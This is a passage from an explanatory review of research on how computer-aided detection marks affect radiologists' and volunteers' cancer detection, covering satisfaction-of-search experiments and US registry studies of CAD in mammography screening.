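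A box in the wrong place did less harm than no box at all, perhaps because cancers were even rarer than usual in images without a box. Of the 3,750 images without a box, 20 had a cancer, or about one in 190. Of the 1,250 with a box, 80 had one, or about one in 16. The low-prevalence effect alone would therefore lead people to give up early on images without a box. The response times fit this explanation. Volunteers took an average of 0.67 seconds to pass a healthy image without a box and 0.75 seconds to pass one with a box, while the unaided group took 0.93 seconds.

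The harder task gave a different pattern. Misplaced boxes still did harm, but on images without a box, volunteers with the aid missed slightly fewer cancers than the unaided group did. This doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that misplaced and absent marks both raise misses above the unaided level. It is weak evidence against that conclusion, though, because volunteers with the aid were much readier to report a mass, which reduces misses regardless of how the aid affects search. They reported one on 32% of healthy images without a box, whereas the unaided group did so on 13% of healthy images.

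In the harder task, volunteers who reported a mass also had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. They identified 74% of the cancers correctly when there was no box and 72% when the box was on the cancer, but only 60% when the box was somewhere else. The drop was smaller in a repeat with a mass in half the images, from 81% with no box to 72% with a misplaced box.

Kunar and colleagues suggest that volunteers took a mass outside the box to be harmless, which would be the kind of reinterpretation that Drew and colleagues did not find with letters. But volunteers reported only that they had seen a mass and did not point to it, so some may instead have been looking at the harmless tissue inside the box and classified that.

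### When and how to show the marks

If marks draw people away from the rest of an image, showing the marks later might help. In 2022 the same laboratory, at the University of Warwick, tested three arrangements, in which marks appeared together with the mammogram, only when the volunteer asked for them after a first search, or automatically after a first search. One image in ten contained a cancer, and the aid correctly marked 60% of the cancers. Each experiment compared two of the arrangements, and its 20 volunteers used both.

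| Experiment | When the marks appeared | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Together with the image | 26% |
| First | On request | 32% |
| Second | Together with the image | 29% |
| Second | After a first search | 21% |

Showing marks on request worked badly, mainly because volunteers asked for them on only 34% of trials. They had little reason to ask, since they faced no penalty for missing a cancer. False alarms on healthy images did fall, from 30% to 17%, largely because volunteers saw fewer false marks. In a later letter-search experiment by Drew and other colleagues, participants earned points for searching well, and showing marks on request reduced the harm from wrong marks.

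Showing the marks after a first search gave the fewest misses, with no significant change in false alarms. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, cite this result as support for second-look reading, the standard American procedure. However, the overall improvement came from images in which the mark was in the wrong place. Delaying the marks did not significantly affect misses on unmarked cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues had found the largest loss in such cases. On correctly marked cancers, the delay raised misses from 6% to 11%. That increase would matter more with software that marks most cancers than it did here.

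Volunteers also took only about half a second to make their second decision, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first. They were probably deciding whether to accept the mark rather than searching the image again.

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, raised a different worry about second-look reading, which is that people who know marks will follow may take the first search less seriously. To test this, the team tracked the eyes of non-expert observers during a task that imitated breast screening. In the first search, before any marks appeared, observers looked at less of the image than they did when no marks were coming.

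The Warwick laboratory's results don't rule out such a safety-net effect, although the laboratory took them as evidence against it. Its experiment compared showing marks after a first search with showing them from the start, and had no condition in which volunteers expected no marks. A first search made while expecting marks could be less thorough than an unaided search and still be better than one with marks already on the screen.

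Adding a warning is easier than redesigning the display, and in 2023 the laboratory tested two warnings. It first told one group that wrong marks were likely to make them miss cancers and another group that marks were a great help. The two groups performed alike. In the second test, the laboratory gave a much blunter warning, telling one group that the marks were often wrong and to ignore them, and told the comparison group to use the marks.

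When half the images contained a cancer, people who received the blunt warning missed fewer of the cancers with a misplaced mark and raised fewer false alarms. They did not miss significantly more of the correctly marked cancers. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, false alarms still fell but misses did not. The warning did not significantly reduce misses on unmarked cancers at either prevalence. The researchers had encouraged the comparison group to trust the aid and gave no group neutral instructions, so that encouragement may account for part of the difference. The FDA's advice to radiologists about unmarked findings is closer in tone to the first warning, which had no effect.

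Patterson and Kunar tested an aid that put a written message beside the mammogram instead of marking locations on it. Four groups of 36 to 39 students each judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of those cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images. Two groups saw a message only with flagged images, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two groups also saw a message with unflagged images, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

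Across the four groups, students missed more of the cancers that the aid did not flag than of those it did. The gap was larger when every image had a message, which suggests that telling readers an image is clear is more dangerous than showing no message. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers overall.

The aid showed messages without a box to draw the eye away from the rest of the image, so attention to a bright marker cannot fully explain reliance on an aid. The messages mainly changed how willing students were to report a cancer. The recommendation to use definite messages only on suspicious images has two weaknesses. First, no group worked without the aid, so the experiments can compare the messages with each other but cannot show that any of them is better than no aid. Second, the group that saw "Cancer Likely" or nothing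 missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

An aid can also direct search without suggesting an answer. In *Errors in Visual Search*, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman report that highlighting the position of every item in a noisy display reduced errors. Such highlights don't show which item is the target, so people have no reason to skip anything. Mammograms are difficult to mark this way because they have no ready-made list of items to highlight.

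### From volunteers to radiologists

These experiments show that an aid can make people miss targets they would otherwise have found, but they are much less useful for estimating how often radiologists do so. The volunteers learned to recognise a handful of pasted masses in a short training session and judged a single image in a second or two, whereas the British radiologists in Taib and colleagues' experiment spent around half a minute on a case. A radiologist also sees several views, can often compare them with earlier mammograms, and knows that a mistake could harm someone. Kunar and colleagues accept that radiologists' expertise may protect them from wrong marks, but also cite a small experiment in which radiologists more often missed masses outside the marked areas, which suggests that any protection is incomplete.

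*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* is an eye-tracking study of 12 breast-screening radiologists from ten institutions, with a median of 12 years' experience. They read mammograms with and without a current AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. According to the Radiological Society of North America, two infrared lights illuminate the radiologist's eyes, and a camera uses the reflections to calculate where on the screen the radiologist is looking.

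With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the regions that contained lesions and looked at less of the breast overall. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* reports no clear change in reading time, mean sensitivity or specificity, although the area under the ROC curve was larger. Drew and colleagues saw a similar pattern with letters, where people spent the same total time searching but more of it on the places the aid had marked.

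Radiologists can reasonably look at less of the breast if the AI marks nearly every cancer. Any harm would come from missing the cancers it leaves unmarked. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports the researchers' concern that AI could draw radiologists' eyes to the areas it marks as suspicious and so encourage automation bias. Taib and colleagues' results on cancers that the AI missed give that concern some support.

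Marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around possible nodules and then, at least two weeks later, without them. With the boxes, they reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at about ten percentage points more of the lung area. *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2015) similarly reports that CAD drew readers to polyps sooner in colon scans but lengthened the reading.

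The chest result has little bearing on unmarked abnormalities, because the eye-movement analysis covered only images on which the box was correct. Those radiologists may have looked around more because a box indicated that something was there. The fixed order is also a problem, because they may simply have been quicker and less thorough the second time.

Matsumoto and colleagues' accuracy figures include 12 X-rays with a nodule but no box. One radiologist found two of these nodules with the aid and eight without it. The other two found one or two more with the aid than without it. The first radiologist agreed with the aid on 95% of all images, while the others agreed on 71% and 77%. Twelve nodules are too few to estimate the size of any effect, but the difference between the radiologists suggests that an average drop in detection of unmarked targets may come largely from a few people who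 follow the aid closely.

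## Satisfaction of search: misses that follow a first finding

*Satisfaction of search* occurs when a reader misses an abnormality because they have already found another one in the same image. It can happen without computer assistance. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a tumour there, and only a later CT scan revealed a second cancer, in her left breast. When radiologists re-examined the mammogram, they saw a sign of the second cancer that the original reader had overlooked.

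Satisfaction of search is a different problem from reliance on marks. A reader who relies on marks can miss a cancer because the software left it unmarked, even if the image contains nothing else of interest. Satisfaction of search requires a first finding, whether by the reader or the software, so it can't easily explain the largest loss in Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment, which was on cases with no marks. It matters most when software correctly marks one abnormality and misses another. Most experiments on marks did not test this situation because their images contained at most one target.

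### Adding a nodule

*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), traces the idea to two radiology authors of the 1960s, Tuddenham and Smith. Both proposed that radiologists who find an abnormality are satisfied that they know what the image means and stop looking. The name "satisfaction of search" comes from this explanation, which nobody tested for about 30 years. Psychologists who study the effect in students now prefer the term "subsequent search misses", because it doesn't assume a cause.

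In 1990, Kevin Berbaum's group at the University of Iowa set the standard for testing satisfaction of search. The researchers start with a set of chest X-rays, about half of which show a real abnormality, such as pneumonia or a broken rib. They copy each image and add to the copy a simulated lung nodule, a small round shadow that can indicate cancer. Radiologists read both versions, and the researchers measure how well the radiologists detect the original abnormalities. The two versions differ only in the nodule, so if radiologists detect the original abnormalities less well when it is present, the nodule is probably the cause. The researchers use the X-rays with no original abnormality to measure how often radiologists raise false alarms, which they need to calculate the area under the ROC curve.

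A simpler comparison, between how often people find a lone target and how often they find a second target after a first, exaggerates the effect. People usually find the easier of two targets first, so the remaining one tends to be harder to find even if finding the first doesn't impair the search. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, corrected for this in two of their own data sets, and the effect was no longer significant in either. Berbaum's method avoids the problem because it counts the original abnormality whether the reader finds it before or after the nodule.

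### Why readers miss the second abnormality

Readers may stop searching early, as Tuddenham and Smith thought. They may keep looking but fail to recognise the next abnormality because the first still occupies their attention or memory. Or they may notice the second abnormality but want stronger evidence before reporting it. These explanations make different predictions about reading times, eye movements and false alarms.

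| Explanation | Time spent on the rest of the image | Eye movements | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader stops early | Falls | Often never reach the missed abnormality | Fall |
| First finding holds the reader's attention | Need not change | Reach it, but the reader doesn't recognise it | Need not change |
| Reader becomes stricter | Need not change | Reach it, and the reader decides against reporting it | Fall |

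Total reading time is a poor measure of whether radiologists stop searching early after a first finding, because it can include the time they spend examining and reporting that finding, as Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search*. In 1991 Berbaum's group found that radiologists missed more of the original abnormalities when a nodule was added to an image, but spent just as long reading it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* therefore treats the idea of early stopping as disproved. But if examining and reporting the nodule takes ten seconds and the total stays the same, the rest of the image has received ten seconds less.

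Eye tracking gives better evidence against early stopping, at least for chest X-rays. Adamo and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. They more often failed to recognise an abnormality they had looked at when the image contained more than one. In a search for letters, by contrast, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. This may be because radiologists know where abnormalities are likely to appear, whereas the letters could be anywhere.

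It is harder to tell whether a radiologist who looked at an abnormality failed to recognise it or decided not to report it. Researchers usually track the eyes and treat a short look as a failure of recognition and a long one as a decision, but no single cut-off suits every kind of abnormality. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues instead had 20 readers say aloud what they were attending to. They attributed fewer of the misses to decisions than eye-tracking cut-offs had, which favours the view that readers often look at the second abnormality without recognising it.

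Cain and Mitroff tested whether the first finding takes up mental capacity by making the first target disappear from the display as soon as people found it. People then missed fewer second targets, apparently because keeping track of the first had used up some of their working memory. Finding one target can also make people look for more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when these resembled the first, but they still missed some when the two were identical.

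Hollingworth and colleagues revived the case for early stopping by measuring search time separately from reporting time. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, some easy to see and others well camouflaged, and asked 60 members of the public to find them. People found 58% of the camouflaged faces that appeared alone but 48% of those that shared a scene with an easy one. When they missed the camouflaged face, they searched for 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy face and 16.5 seconds if the scene had none. Eighteen radiologists at a congress in Vienna showed a larger drop, from 69% to 50%, and also gave up sooner after finding an easy face.

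Stopping sooner was partly sensible in this task. Each member of the public saw 60 scenes. An easy face appeared in 36 of them, and 12 of those 36 also had a second face. Of the other 24 scenes, 12 contained a camouflaged face. The chance of there being another face after finding an easy one was therefore one in three, compared with a one-in-two chance of a camouflaged face when no easy one had been found. Participants weren't told these odds and got no feedback during the main session, but they may have picked up a rough sense of them. Those who searched for longer after a first find tended to show a smaller effect, although the correlation was modest (−0.32).

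### Marks that were always right

In principle, CAD could reduce satisfaction of search. If software finds the nodule, the reader should have more attention left for everything else. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) tested this with an ideal version of the software in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*. Sixteen readers each read 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Simulated marks pointed to every nodule and to nothing else.

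The marks worked as intended on the nodules, with readers reporting 49 of them, compared with 43 in an earlier experiment without marks. But the area under the ROC curve for the original abnormalities was still lower when the nodule was present, at 0.65 instead of 0.68. There were no false marks, so they can't have caused this loss.

The drop from 0.68 to 0.65 is small, and it was significant only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided one. It also doesn't show that the marks did harm, because every nodule came with a mark and the drop combines the effects of both. Berbaum and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing this drop with the one in the earlier experiment, and found no significant difference. With so few readers, that comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from the marks.

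Readers also seemed stricter about reporting the original abnormalities than readers in the earlier research without marks, though the difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.052). The researchers suggested that readers with marks may have searched less for other abnormalities, which would fit the reduced search that Drew and colleagues recorded with letters. The procedure may have encouraged this, because the researchers told readers to accept or reject the mark and then go on to describe other abnormal features, so readers probably dealt with the marked spot first. Second-look reading reverses that order, so the result may not apply to radiologists who complete a careful search before they see any marks.

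The marks covered every nodule but none of the other abnormalities. A more accurate nodule detector would not have helped with those, because the simulated one was already perfect.

### A reluctance to report

By 2015 the effect had changed. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. This time the nodule made no difference to how accurately the radiologists told images with another abnormality from images without one (P = 0.93), but it made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities. They moved along the same ROC curve instead of dropping to a lower one. At the midpoint of their range of thresholds, they reported 34.6% of the original abnormalities without the nodule and 29.0% with it, while false alarms about abnormalities other than nodules fell from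 11.5% to 7.5%.

A drop in false alarms does not help a patient whose pneumonia goes unreported, but it changes the likely explanation for the miss. Readers whose attention was stuck on the nodule should have become less accurate, and these readers did not. Early stopping could produce the same pattern as a stricter threshold, since someone who searches less will report fewer abnormalities, real or not. Berbaum and colleagues rejected early stopping because inspection time had not changed, but that argument is weaker if the time includes the seconds readers spent on the nodule.

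When the researchers reanalysed their experiments from 1990 and 2000, they found that readers had become stricter in those too, but also less accurate. It is unclear why the loss of accuracy later disappeared. Radiologists had switched from film to screens in the meantime, and their training had changed. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017) reports a repeat with 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day, and Adamo and colleagues count it as another case of a stricter threshold.

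### Mixed results from CT

A CT scan consists of many slices, so researchers can measure how long a reader spends on the parts that don't contain the nodule. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2013) did this in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, with 32 trainee radiologists in two experiments. When the scans contained added nodules, readers missed more of the other abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms, and the area under the ROC curve did not change. Hollingworth and colleagues report that readers spent an average of 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the others. Total viewing time hardly changed, so early stopping could have gone unnoticed in the X-ray experiments.

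In *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*, Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013) added other abnormalities to chest scans and measured whether 15 trainees still found the nodules. They saw no satisfaction of search, possibly because the trainees found few nodules even when nothing else was present. Simulated marks on the nodules made nodule detection much more accurate, with no loss in detecting the other abnormalities.

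That is the best evidence that marks can help readers find one kind of abnormality without making them miss more of the others. It also tests marks more directly than the 2007 experiment did, because it compared readers' detection of the other abnormalities with and without marks on the nodules. However, readers did the session with marks on a return visit, so remembering some of the scans or having more practice could have hidden a small drop in detection of the other abnormalities.

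### Checklists and other remedies

Tuddenham proposed that radiologists search systematically instead of letting their eyes wander. The think-aloud experiment seemed to support this, because readers who described their search were unexpectedly protected from the effect. Berbaum's group suspected that talking had led each reader to work through an informal checklist, so they tried a formal one.

In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) had 20 readers use a checklist on the X-rays from the think-aloud experiment. The added nodules no longer had a detectable effect, but the readers were much less accurate overall, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those who had talked through their search. The researchers advised against the checklist, which they thought might have clashed with the way each radiologist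 normally searches.

Readers also had to look away from the image to use the checklist. Ten years later, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) removed that drawback by testing a spoken version in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*. The twenty radiologists were still much more reluctant to report other abnormalities when a nodule was present. These experiments give little reason to expect much from systematic search, though it is still standard advice. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends a structured survey of the whole mammogram before concentrating on the main finding.

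It seems more promising to hide the first finding once the reader has reported it, given Cain and Mitroff's result with disappearing targets. Software could easily do this, but Adamo and colleagues list it only as an idea for future research.

### From chest images to mammograms

Most of this evidence comes from chest images, so applying it to mammography is an extrapolation. Chest X-rays can show dozens of unrelated conditions, while a screening reader looks for signs of one disease. Applying the evidence to written critiques is a larger extrapolation because nobody in these experiments was checking text, but a critique that names one flaw could also act as a first finding and lead the reader to miss others.

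In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) noted that nobody had yet studied the effect in breast cancer detection. They showed computer-generated breast images with up to two lesions to 34 people with breast-imaging experience, about half of them trainees, and to 42 students. Participants found 52.2% of lone lesions but 29.6% of second lesions after finding a first.

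That gap of more than 22 points probably overstates the effect. Adamo and colleagues compared each second lesion with the same lesion alone in an otherwise identical image, which removes much of the bias towards harder targets. Some bias remains because a lesion that someone happens to spot quickly counts as the first find and drops out of the comparison. The images were also unrealistic, all using the same mass shape and the same single calcification. The experienced readers found no more lesions than the students did, which suggests the task made little use of their skill.

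In screening, missing a second abnormality often makes no difference to the recall decision, because the first finding is enough to bring the woman back. The miss does more damage when the first finding is harmless, as it usually is, for example when the reader has accepted a false CAD mark. Further tests may then clear the reported area, and the woman may go home with a cancer that nobody has examined.

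## Registry studies of routine screening in the United States

When a radiologist misses a cancer at screening, the practice may never find out, because the woman may later be diagnosed at a different hospital. To find these missed cancers, American researchers link mammogram records to cancer registries, which collect diagnoses from across a region. Most of the large CAD studies used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network of mammogram registries in several states.

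The mammogram record shows whether the radiologist recalled the woman, and the cancer registry shows whether she was diagnosed with breast cancer within the following year. If she was, the study counts the cancer as caught if the radiologist had recalled her and as missed otherwise. Specificity is the share of women without a diagnosis whom the radiologist did not recall.

Registry studies cover routine screening, where cancer is as rare as usual and radiologists aren't reading for an experiment. They avoid the unrepresentative test sets of the reader experiments, but facilities chose whether to buy CAD rather than being assigned it at random. Those that bought it may have had different patients and radiologists from those that didn't.

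### Seven facilities that adopted CAD

In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted the ImageChecker during that time, so the researchers could compare their results before and after adoption, and with those of the 36 facilities that never used CAD.

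| | Adopters before CAD | Adopters with CAD | Never used CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 313,259 |
| Cancers diagnosed within a year | 438 | 156 | 1,757 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | 14.3 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.70 |

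After the seven facilities adopted CAD, their radiologists recalled about 31 more women per 1,000, and biopsies rose by 19.7%. Both increases were statistically significant, as was the fall in specificity, but the 3.6-percentage-point rise in sensitivity was not. Only 156 cancers were in the CAD period, so that rise amounts to five or six cancers. The researchers estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, to measure its effect on sensitivity properly.

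Fenton and colleagues calculated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. These figures seem to assume that the uncertain rise in sensitivity was real. A calculation based on the detection rate, which barely changed, would give about 600 extra recalls per additional cancer.

The most damaging result was a lower area under the ROC curve with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919, P = 0.005). A drop that large suggests lower accuracy as well as more recalls. But these figures come from a statistical model that adjusted for many differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, and the group without CAD included the 36 facilities that never used it.

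The raw figures for the seven adopters look less alarming. A common simplification is to assume that readers' suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for women with cancer and one for women without. The adopters' sensitivity and specificity then imply an area under the ROC curve of 0.936 before CAD and 0.934 with it. By this rough calculation, radiologists using CAD recalled more women but distinguished those with cancer from those without almost as well as before.

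### Objections and replies

*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) collected the reactions of radiologists and manufacturers. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist, objected that the radiologists at the CAD facilities were less experienced and still learning to use the software, and that the women screened there were at lower risk of cancer. This is a good objection to comparing the seven facilities that adopted CAD with the other 36, but it is weaker against the before-and-after comparison, because the patients and radiologists at the seven changed little.

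The facilities that adopted CAD had also started with an unusually low recall rate, so some of the increase might have happened anyway as their rate moved back towards the average. But it rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, well above the 11.2% at facilities that never used CAD.

Fenton answered the objection about inexperience with the software by saying that the seven facilities had used it for 18 months on average, and that "a learning curve that lasts 18 months is important in its own right". Leaving out each facility's first three months made no substantial difference, and the researchers found no sign that the effects of CAD faded over time. Their answer to the complaint that the software was out of date was weaker, because they knew the manufacturer had updated it since 2002 and could say only that they had seen no study of community practice in which newer versions improved detection.

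Critics also thought the study undervalued the kind of cancer that CAD was helping to find, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. At facilities that adopted CAD, detection of DCIS rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, while that of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Neither change was statistically significant, but the share of cancers that were DCIS rose from 28.1% to 37.4%, which was just significant. DCIS often appears as microcalcifications, which CAD marks very reliably.

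Stephen Feig, a radiologist, told Ridley that most DCIS becomes invasive, so finding more of it is a benefit. Fenton answered that many of these tumours may grow too slowly to ever cause the woman problems, and that regular mammography might catch others early enough without CAD. The study could not settle the disagreement because it had no data on how large or advanced the cancers were when radiologists found them.

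### A larger study of film mammograms

Fenton told Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, that he repeated the study because the first one covered few facilities in the early days of CAD and did not look at tumour stage or size. The new study covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. According to NEJM Clinician, 1,013 of the cancers were in women screened with CAD, more than six times as many as in the first study. The two studies are only partly independent because they drew on the same consortium and the second covered all the states and years of the first.

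False alarms increased much less this time. Specificity at the adopting facilities fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Sensitivity did not change significantly.

MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) gives the adjusted results as odds ratios. The odds of catching a cancer are the number caught divided by the number missed. The odds ratio is the odds with CAD divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.06 for all cancers, 0.96 for invasive cancers and 1.55 for DCIS, none significantly different from 1.

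The raw detection rate fell from 3.6 to 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms after facilities adopted CAD. CAD probably did not cause the fall, because the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics, their use of hormone therapy and the year of the mammogram (odds ratio 1.01).

If CAD were helping radiologists find invasive cancers earlier, the cancers found with it should have been smaller and less advanced. In the study, invasive cancers averaged 18.6 mm before CAD and 19.4 mm with it, and the share at stage 1 was 60% before and 58% with it. Neither difference was significant after adjustment.

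The study still had two weaknesses. All the mammograms were on film, and scanning film for the software can degrade the image. The researchers also assumed that radiologists used CAD for every mammogram once their facility had it. If radiologists often didn't use it, the study would have underestimated CAD's effects, good or bad.

### Cancers that nobody counts as missed

Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argued that both of Fenton's studies could have hidden a real benefit. In both studies, a cancer counted as missed only if the woman was diagnosed within a year. If a radiologist overlooked a small cancer that was then found at her next screen two years later, the first mammogram counted as a correct negative.

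Levman gives the example of a centre that catches 800 cancers a year, while another 200 women are diagnosed after a negative mammogram, so its measured sensitivity is 80%. The centre then installs CAD and catches 100 more cancers, which it would otherwise have found at a later screen. It now finds 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity rises by less than two percentage points, to 81.8% (900 out of 1,100). If the study had counted those 100 cancers as missed before CAD, sensitivity would have started at 72.7%.

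Levman is right about the measure, but the example also predicts a clear jump in the detection rate, which neither study found. An average over two or more years can hide a gain, because if CAD finds extra cancers in the first round of screening, fewer are left for the second. The cancers should still be smaller and less advanced when radiologists find them, but the 2011 study found no such change in invasive cancers. The shift towards DCIS is better evidence for Levman, though its value to patients is disputed.

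Levman also suggests that this way of counting may help explain why the 2011 study reported higher sensitivity at facilities without CAD. That is harder to accept, because measured sensitivity still rises in the worked example, even though leaving out cancers found at a later screen can shrink the gain.

Even if CAD finds some cancers earlier, patients may benefit little. The biostatistician Donald Berry argued in an editorial, excerpted in The Hospitalist's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011), that CAD brings a diagnosis forward by only a short time and that few tumours would spread in that time. He thought even a large randomised trial might not detect an effect on deaths.

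Fenton and other colleagues later studied 409,459 mammograms from Medicare patients, all women aged 67 to 89, according to cancer.fr's *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection*. They again linked CAD with more DCIS. The ASCO Post quotes their warning that much of this may be overdiagnosis, particularly in older women, who are more likely to die of something else before the DCIS causes harm.

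### Digital mammograms

By 2015, when Lehman and colleagues published their study, most American screening had moved from film to digital images, which software can analyse without a scanner. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The rates below are model estimates, so the rates for the two kinds of cancer do not add up exactly to the total.

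| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed within a year | 2,520 | 639 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| All cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS detected per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. The adjusted odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10). From a starting sensitivity of 87.3%, that interval corresponds to anything from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about one. A large gain in sensitivity is therefore unlikely, unless the two groups differed in some way that masked it.

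A separate analysis was less favourable to CAD. It covered the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer, and compared areas under the part of the ROC curve in which they worked. The area was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without it (P = 0.0023). Specificity was nearly the same in both conditions, so radiologists with CAD weren't simply accepting more false alarms to find more cancers.

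This study addressed several earlier criticisms. It included far more cancers read with CAD, and it used digital images. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with CAD can't easily explain them.

Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms that had not been randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD. Non-Hispanic white women accounted for 83% of the mammograms read with CAD but only 49% of those read without it. Women in the CAD group had also been screened more recently, with 73% of their mammograms taken about a year after the last one, compared with 58% in the other group. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% when the last mammogram was about a year earlier and 88% when it was about two years earlier, presumably because cancers have more time to grow and become easier to see. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for both differences,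 but facilities may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

In a commentary on the study, Fenton added that digital images may have improved so much that they obscured any small benefit of CAD that researchers might once have detected. This would explain why CAD no longer helped, but not why sensitivity might be lower with it.

### The same radiologists with and without CAD

The most worrying result in the 2015 study comes from 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves removes the differences in skill that can bias a comparison of users with non-users.

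Lehman suggested in a statement from Group Health Research Institute that radiologists may depend too much on CAD and ignore suspicious areas that it leaves unmarked. Taplin's experiment supports that explanation, because readers did worse on masses that CAD hadn't marked. But Lehman and colleagues advised caution because their result came from a subgroup analysis.

The typical radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of mammograms, and the whole group read only 45,990 without it. At the study's average cancer rate, those mammograms would include about 230 cancers, so the 6.3-point gap amounts to around 14 cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval is also very close to 1.

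The mammograms weren't randomly assigned either. Sites with CAD may have had different patients and equipment from sites without it. The researchers thought radiologists might also have used CAD for more difficult cases, which would make it look worse. In this analysis they adjusted for age, race or ethnicity, and time since the last mammogram, but not for the year of the examination, which they included in the main comparison.

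The gap is also so large that over-reliance, though it may well contribute, is unlikely to account for all of it. If CAD marks 85% of cancers and doesn't help with any of them, radiologists would have to lose 42 points of sensitivity on the other 15% for overall sensitivity to fall by 6.3 points. If CAD marks 75%, as in the UK trial, they would have to lose 25 points. Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment and Taib and colleagues' study found losses of about that size on some unmarked cancers, but the UK trial found a loss of only about 2 points.

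### Ignored marks or cancelled effects

None of the registry studies scored marked and unmarked cancers separately, so they cannot show whether radiologists ignored the marks or whether gains and losses cancelled. For example, if the software marked the cancers of 850 women in a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with cancer, radiologists could detect more of those 850 cancers and fewer of the other 150, leaving the total unchanged.

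| | Marked cancers caught (of 850) | Unmarked cancers caught (of 150) | All cancers caught (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CAD | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| CAD, marks ignored | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| CAD, gains and losses cancel | 782 | 68 | 850 |

Sensitivity is 85% in every row, but in the last row 17 women benefit from the software and 17 others have a cancer that the radiologist misses but would have caught without it.

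Robert Nishikawa, who researches CAD at the University of Chicago, favours the first explanation. He told Yeager, for *In CAD We Trust?*, that false marks so outnumber useful ones that radiologists learn to distrust them all and give them little attention. He expected facilities that reviewed their missed cancers to find some that the software had marked and the radiologist had dismissed.

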